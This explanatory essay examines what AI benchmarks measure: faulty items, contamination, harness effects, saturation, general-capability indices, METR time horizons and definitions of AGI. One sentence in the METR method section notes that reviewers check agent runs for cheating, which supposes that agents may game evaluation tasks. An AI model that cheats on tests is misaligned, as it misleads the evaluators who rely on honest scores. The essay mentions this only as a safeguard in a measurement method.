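If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order, and a test of something else should rank them differently. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

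Desai and colleagues found that reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as closely as they agreed with each other. They also hid a fifth of the models' answers and predicted them from the rest. For a reasoning test and a knowledge test, assuming two separate abilities instead of one improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Making the same assumption for two reasoning tests improved the predictions by 0.016.

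The result from Desai and colleagues shows that a high score on a reasoning test is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. It doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading age because both rise as children grow. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this effect.

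In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used another language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever subject the benchmarks covered.

Some tests probably don't measure what their names suggest. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a model might be told that a man and a woman both go to the gym, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ matched their ranking on reasoning tests more closely than their ranking on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model.

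### Faulty items

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying engineers to remove bad problems from an older test. In its 2026 audit, it re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% were extremely difficult or impossible to solve because of serious faults.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the description left out.

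These faults affected about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the practical limit. Because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, it would have missed most tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company later audited the test's 731 public tasks, judged about 30% of them broken, and withdrew its recommendation. A review led by AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken.

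If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them, since the sound tasks make up only 70%. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests don't check the whole request. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. Broken tasks can therefore make a score too high or too low.

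Experts who write benchmark problems also make mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI, with support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

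### Items the model has seen before

The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are public, so they can easily end up in models' training data. This is called contamination, and it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later release of the software.

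OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could repeat the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen. To measure the gain, testers can write new problems of the same kind and compare the scores. Bean and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found significantly lower scores on the new problems.

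Keeping a benchmark's problems secret prevents most contamination but makes errors harder to find. Outsiders can inspect every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but most of FrontierMath's users had to trust Epoch until it reviewed the problems itself.

Contamination also means that a measured capability isn't always a lower limit on a model's real ability, because a model that has memorised the answers may score well above it.

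### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC, tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They came from tests with different harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the other, at about $19,000.

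The first, the Standard harness, carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

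The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

On the conditional analysis, the higher score better indicates what Astra can do. The Provider Adapter doesn't play the games for Astra, and keeping the model's reasoning is rather like letting a person remember what she was thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions, though those conditions may suit some models better than others.

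Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. Many reports, including TNW's own by its admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI rounds the score to 98%.

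In between, Epoch removed 7 of the original 50 problems and corrected 12 of the remaining 43. These changes can't explain most of the rise. Astra solved 42 of the 43, so it must have solved at least 30 of the 31 that Epoch hadn't changed. Those 30 alone are 60% of the original set.

With so few items, chance also matters. If a model has probability p of solving each of n items drawn at random, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For 43 items and a score of 50%, this gives

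1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, we would need about 384 items. The formula works badly near 0% or 100%, but a standard alternative, the Wilson interval, gives a range of roughly 88% to nearly 100% for 42 out of 43.

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise, because only the items on which they differ matter. Suppose one model solves every problem that another does, plus four more, which gives it a lead of 9 points on Tier 4. If the two were equally good, each of those four problems would be equally likely to favour either model, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. The lead therefore isn't strong evidence of a difference between them.

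All these calculations assume that the items are independent and randomly sampled, but few benchmarks are random samples. The items may not be independent either. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from only 12 projects, and a model that is very familiar with one project may solve many of the problems from it. Adding more problems from the same projects would narrow the interval without making the score a better guide to performance on other software.

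When a system saturates a test, this shows only that it has reached the top of that test's scale. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, solved two, a score of 3%. This is compatible with the Tier 4 score because somebody had already solved the Tier 4 problems, while Bloom chose these from problems that had defeated everyone, including earlier AI systems. Solving even two of them is a greater achievement than a score of 3% suggests.

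### Tests drawn from paid work

Good results on exam questions don't guarantee good results at work. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model doesn't correct its mistakes, it will complete about 35% of jobs without an error. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

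The accuracy a system needs also depends on its use, so a percentage alone doesn't show whether the system is good enough. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for identifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

Two tests from autumn 2025 take their tasks from paid work. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal document or a sales presentation. Other professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the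 AI system's version.

When these tests came out, the best model did at least as well as the expert on just under half of GDPval's tasks, but the best system on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Those systems are now about a year old, so neither figure describes current ones. The gap between the figures comes mainly from differences between the tests. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects usually took people longer, and many required video, drawings or three-dimensional models, which were harder for AI systems to produce and check than documents. GDPval's reviewers compared the model's work with an expert's, so a model could win even if neither piece of work was good enough to use. The Remote Labor Index's reviewers judged whether a client would accept the work, and a client may reject an otherwise excellent video because the sound is missing.

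Tests of this kind help with the problems described above. OpenAI says that private authors reduce contamination in GDPval, and that trained reviewers can judge whole pieces of work, so a good solution doesn't fail for using the wrong function name. But reviewers are expensive and may disagree. Both tests also give the system the full instructions at the start, so they leave out much of what makes a job difficult, such as finding out what the client wants.

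Human preference is another measure of usefulness, and it too can differ from results on tests of ability. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on two earlier versions of ARC with their ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that did better on ARC did not necessarily do better on LMArena. This could mean ARC's puzzles have little to do with everyday usefulness, or that people's votes depend on qualities other than ability, such as style.

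### What benchmarks do well

Before researchers had shared benchmarks, they could hardly compare their results. Raji and colleagues report that few developers of face recognition programs tested them on the same pictures before an American government programme began supplying a common set in 1993. In speech recognition and machine translation, a shared test with automatic scoring let researchers check their progress every hour instead of twice a year.

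Benchmarks also give credit only for success. On τ-bench, for example, error messages raised smaller models' effective empowerment but did not count toward their scores.

A benchmark's items are fixed, so other people can repeat the test and look for mistakes in it. OpenAI's engineers could point to the exact line that made a hidden test unfair, and Epoch could correct its problems and rescore the models. It would be much harder to check a developer's general impression that a new model is more capable.

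How useful a benchmark score is depends on what we want to know. A developer who runs the old and new versions of a model on the same items, with the same harness, can learn a good deal even from an imperfect test, because most of the test's faults affect both versions equally. A company deciding whether to replace its programmers with a model has to rely on all three inferences, and would learn more from trying the model on a random sample of its own work.

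## Can many test results be reduced to one number?

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even ones as different as classics and music. Later psychologists found the same pattern with almost every kind of mental test. They call it the positive manifold, meaning that the correlations between the tests are all above zero.

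Because the scores rise and fall together, one number can summarize many of them. Statisticians look for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4. The best weighted sum accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 46% of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 10%, the same as any one test. Psychologists use the term general factor, or g, for what the tests have in common.

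The general factor describes how people in a population differ from each other, and nobody has found a quantity inside a person that corresponds to it. If all the pupils in a school had identical scores, there would be no general factor, although every pupil could still read and calculate. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate even if no single ability underlies them all. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.5.

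### The same pattern in language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor across 591 models that accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), with a sample of only 19 models, also found that all five of its benchmarks contributed positively to the main component.

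These shares depend on which tests the researchers include. Ten arithmetic tests would produce a very strong general factor, but it would reflect only arithmetic ability. Ilić and Gignac suspect their tests were too alike, so they declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. The researchers who found 75% took that figure partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

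The number of factors is uncertain too. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, but their analysis produced three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests varied enough to cover most of human intelligence, and AI systems may need a different set.

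A more basic objection is that newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect from their comparison of benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median is nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for benchmarks in the same category (0.79), but Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations.

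Scores in two subjects can be strongly correlated across models of different ages even if they are uncorrelated among models of the same age. Suppose four models come out in the same year with mathematics and law scores of (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10). Among these four, doing well in one subject doesn't make a model more likely to do well in the other. Two years later, four new models repeat the pattern with every score 20 points higher. The newer models are better at both subjects, perhaps because their developers worked on both, so the correlation between mathematics and law across all eight models is 0.8.

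### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A weighted sum needs scores on the same tests, and few models have taken the same ones. Item response theory avoids this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. It uses the formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues started from:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is ability, b is difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

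Suppose two models take three items with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, all with a = 1. Model A gets only the easy item right, and model B gets the easy and the middle one right. We look for the ability that makes each model's answers most probable. When all items have the same a, this is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. It is about −1.1 for model A and 1.1 for model B, which gives these chances of success:

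| Model | Easy item | Middle item | Hard item | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (θ = −1.1) | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| B (θ = 1.1) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 2.0 |

A third model that failed the easy item but solved the other two would also get an ability of 1.1, because it has two correct answers. Yet at that ability, its pattern of answers is about 55 times less probable than model B's. Many such patterns are a reason to suspect that an item is faulty, that the model had memorised some answers, or that the items test more than one ability.

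We took the difficulties as given here. In practice, a computer starts with rough guesses for abilities and difficulties, then adjusts both until the predicted results are as close as possible to the real ones. If a model gets every item right, the formula alone can't be used to estimate its ability, because a higher value always fits better. This is how saturation appears in item response theory.

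### Joining benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single items. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α shows how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

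Because models share a scale with benchmarks, we can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models connect them. In this invented example, both slopes are 1, and the figures in brackets are predictions:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | (12%) | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| New | (98%) | 88% | 4 |

The old model scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 0. The middle model scored 88% on the same benchmark, so the model's capability is 2. It scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. The new model is then 2 units above the hard benchmark and 4 above the old model.

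Only the middle model connects the two benchmarks. If it had memorised answers to the hard benchmark and scored 88%, we would conclude that the two benchmarks were equally difficult and that the new model was no better than the middle one. Real data contain many such connections, so a single misleading score matters less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

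The method would give a benchmark almost twice as much weight if someone split it into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, even though the questions were the same. Item response theory avoids this flaw by using single items. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and errors in them carry over into the result.

### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. By June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores have no maximum.

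An ECI score is easier to understand next to benchmark results. GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an ECI of about 142. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME competition and 19% on a 2025 version of FrontierMath.

The same gain in capability can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If GPT-4 scored 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula predicts about 74% for GPT-5. With a slope of 3, it predicts 96%.

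Epoch AI's published scores are 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The best score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

To conclude from this that progress sped up, we have to assume that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the spacing between scores comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ.

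The algebra supports the objection. If we define A as e to the power C and B as e to the power D, the formula with a slope of 1 becomes

score = A / (A + B).

Both scales predict exactly the same scores, but capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second. Steady progress on the first is therefore exponential progress on the second. The benchmark scores support the order of the models, which is the same on both scales, but they can't show which scale is right.

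### What is left over

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what remains in the data behind ECI after removing the main component. This method first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variance, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on.

The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from random noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer or running a simulated factory, but worse than expected at interpreting video and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI called this second component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

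Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

The general factor may reflect one ability or many. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines success at very different tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

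Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark for something no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. Such a test is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

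### Difficulty in human working time

ECI infers difficulty from how models perform, so its units have no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length is the time a person needs, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

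METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates.
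3. It runs each model six times on each task, with software that lets the model use tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is

P(success) = σ(β · log₂(h / t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. This is item response theory again, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The difference is that human times fix the difficulties in advance.

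Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. On a four-hour task, which is two doublings longer, its chance of success is σ(−1.2), or 23%. For an 80% chance of success, the task must be x doublings shorter, where σ(0.6x) = 0.8. This gives x = 2.3, so the task must be about five times shorter (2^2.3), and the model's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be 18 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

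Even among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from which task a user has, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

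### From minutes to many hours

The first five rows below come from the table that METR (2026) published in January with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
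| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. On the January figures, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

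The intervals grew wider because METR was running out of difficult tasks. To estimate a model's horizon accurately, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left almost nothing to set an upper limit on its horizon. METR's David Rein stressed that such measurements are "extremely noisy."

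METR now labels time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. In June 2026 it gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours) and did not consider them robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

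### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The human times are less certain than the precise horizons suggest. In the January set, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimated ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample of people "exceedingly small" and biased towards METR's own peers.

A model's horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. METR's testers had never seen the projects, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would usually finish sooner. That person might take 20 minutes on a task that METR counts as two hours, and using their times would make the model's horizon correspondingly shorter.

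In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care METR took in building its tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of their difficulty. Language models have long failed at things that take people seconds, such as finding the letter r in "strawberry". A task can also take people a long time only because it is laborious. METR excludes some of these cases by requiring that a task can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task.

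Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian refitted the results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without this assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, the assumption holds fairly well. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time is a usable measure of difficulty for these tasks, but equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress.

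The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models now looked weaker and newer ones stronger. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had few tasks in some ranges of length, and that many of its tasks lasting a few hours were cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised a model's horizon considerably by training it on such contests.

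### Other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. The horizons showed similar exponential growth but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so one model might have a horizon of days for some tasks and minutes for others.

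Time horizons vary even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

If we fit METR's curve to the first two figures, using the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. They are further apart than in the earlier example because the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer (β is 0.46). Length predicts difficulty less well in this work, probably because the tasks vary so much in other ways.

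Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's fuller data, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. For Google he gets about 9 minutes. He compares these with horizons inferred from ECI. When the index began, the time horizon doubled with roughly every 5 points gained, so the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would imply a tenfold increase, to about 38 hours at 50%. At 80%, Naam finds that the horizons inferred from ECI are 33 times as long as the one he gets for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

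Part of this gap comes from differences in how long the humans take. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would reduce the 33 to about 3. The rest may come from the tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a vague request and then judge whether the result is useful.

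METR's November update tested the judgement of AI models. Newsroom America reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What one number predicts

A combined score predicts results on similar tests well. Ho and colleagues compared how well different scores predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon, using R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. Their combined score had an R² of 0.85, while the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six of the 18 had a higher R² than the combined score, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each of the six had data for at most 13 models, about half as many as the combined score had.

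Researchers also use such scores to track how fast AI is improving. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that scores on the company's own version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

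A single score predicts performance less well for specialised models than for general ones. Epoch AI says a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A hospital choosing between a general model and one built to read X-rays would learn little from their ECI scores. It would need an ability profile, which scores each ability separately, or a test on its own X-rays.

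## What makes a system general rather than only capable?

A program that reads X-rays better than any radiologist is very capable but not general. A phone assistant that can set an alarm, translate a menu and add up a bill is fairly general, although none of these tasks is hard. An average score over many benchmarks mixes the two properties, because it rises both when a system learns new kinds of task and when it improves at those it could already do.

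Most definitions of generality count tasks. Another approach puts tasks in order of difficulty and looks at which ones a system fails.

### Counting tasks on a list

The forum post *Horizontal vs vertical generality* defines a system's horizontal generality as the number of tasks on a long list that it can contribute to. The list starts with inventing a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and forming a cat that catches mice and raises kittens. On these three tasks, a cat scores 1, a calculator 2 and a superintelligence 3.

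A calculator scores as more general than a cat if we count the tasks each can contribute to, because contributing to a task is much easier than completing it. One proposal therefore adds vertical generality, the share of a task's mental work that a system can do. The cat scores higher on this measure because it does all the mental work that being a cat requires, while a calculator does very little of the thinking behind a skyscraper.

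Commenters disagreed about what counts as help. One suggested that an AI system able to improve its own software would be vertically general. Another replied that people would still have to provide its electricity and hardware. A cat doesn't make its own food, water or air either, so we have to decide which resources count as part of the surroundings. The commenters settled on a system that pays for its electricity and computing with money it earns, which seemed to them as self-sufficient as an animal.

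The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard. The paper describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. It compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who can't write English.

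| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

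A system must reach a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to count as general at that level. In 2023, ChatGPT was already competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues rated it only "emerging" overall because it was weaker at most other tasks.

Under this definition, whether a system is general depends on the level of performance required. Suppose a system scores above the 90th percentile on two of ten tasks, between the 50th and 90th on five, and below the 50th on three. It is competent at seven tasks but expert at only two, so it is general at the competent level but narrow at the expert level.

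Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a test of generality should include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people don't do well at everything either. They also think nobody could list every task a general system can do, so testers should keep adding new ones. A tester can show that a system is not general by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If testers keep looking and find only very unusual failures, they can treat the system as general for practical purposes.

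*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, credits the scheme with treating generality explicitly. It mainly criticizes the lack of an agreed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, which leaves these decisions tied to the company that wrote the scheme. A later paper from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, instead of an open list of tasks.

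A system is either narrow or general in the DeepMind table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees instead, plus a zero for systems that can't do anything:

1. The agent masters a single task, such as one game.
2. It masters a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works across several areas that need different mental abilities.
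4. It works across the majority of areas of human mental work.
5. It can do every mental task that people can.

On one scale of generality, AlphaGo scores 1, Waymo's self-driving car scores 2, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score 3. Autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals are scored separately. Waymo's car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three but is less general, because it only drives.

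Each level of the scale still covers a wide range of systems. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get a 3, although ChatGPT-3.5 could only chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is described as also being able to use tools such as a web browser.

### General-purpose models in European law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of "general-purpose" AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a "wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range.

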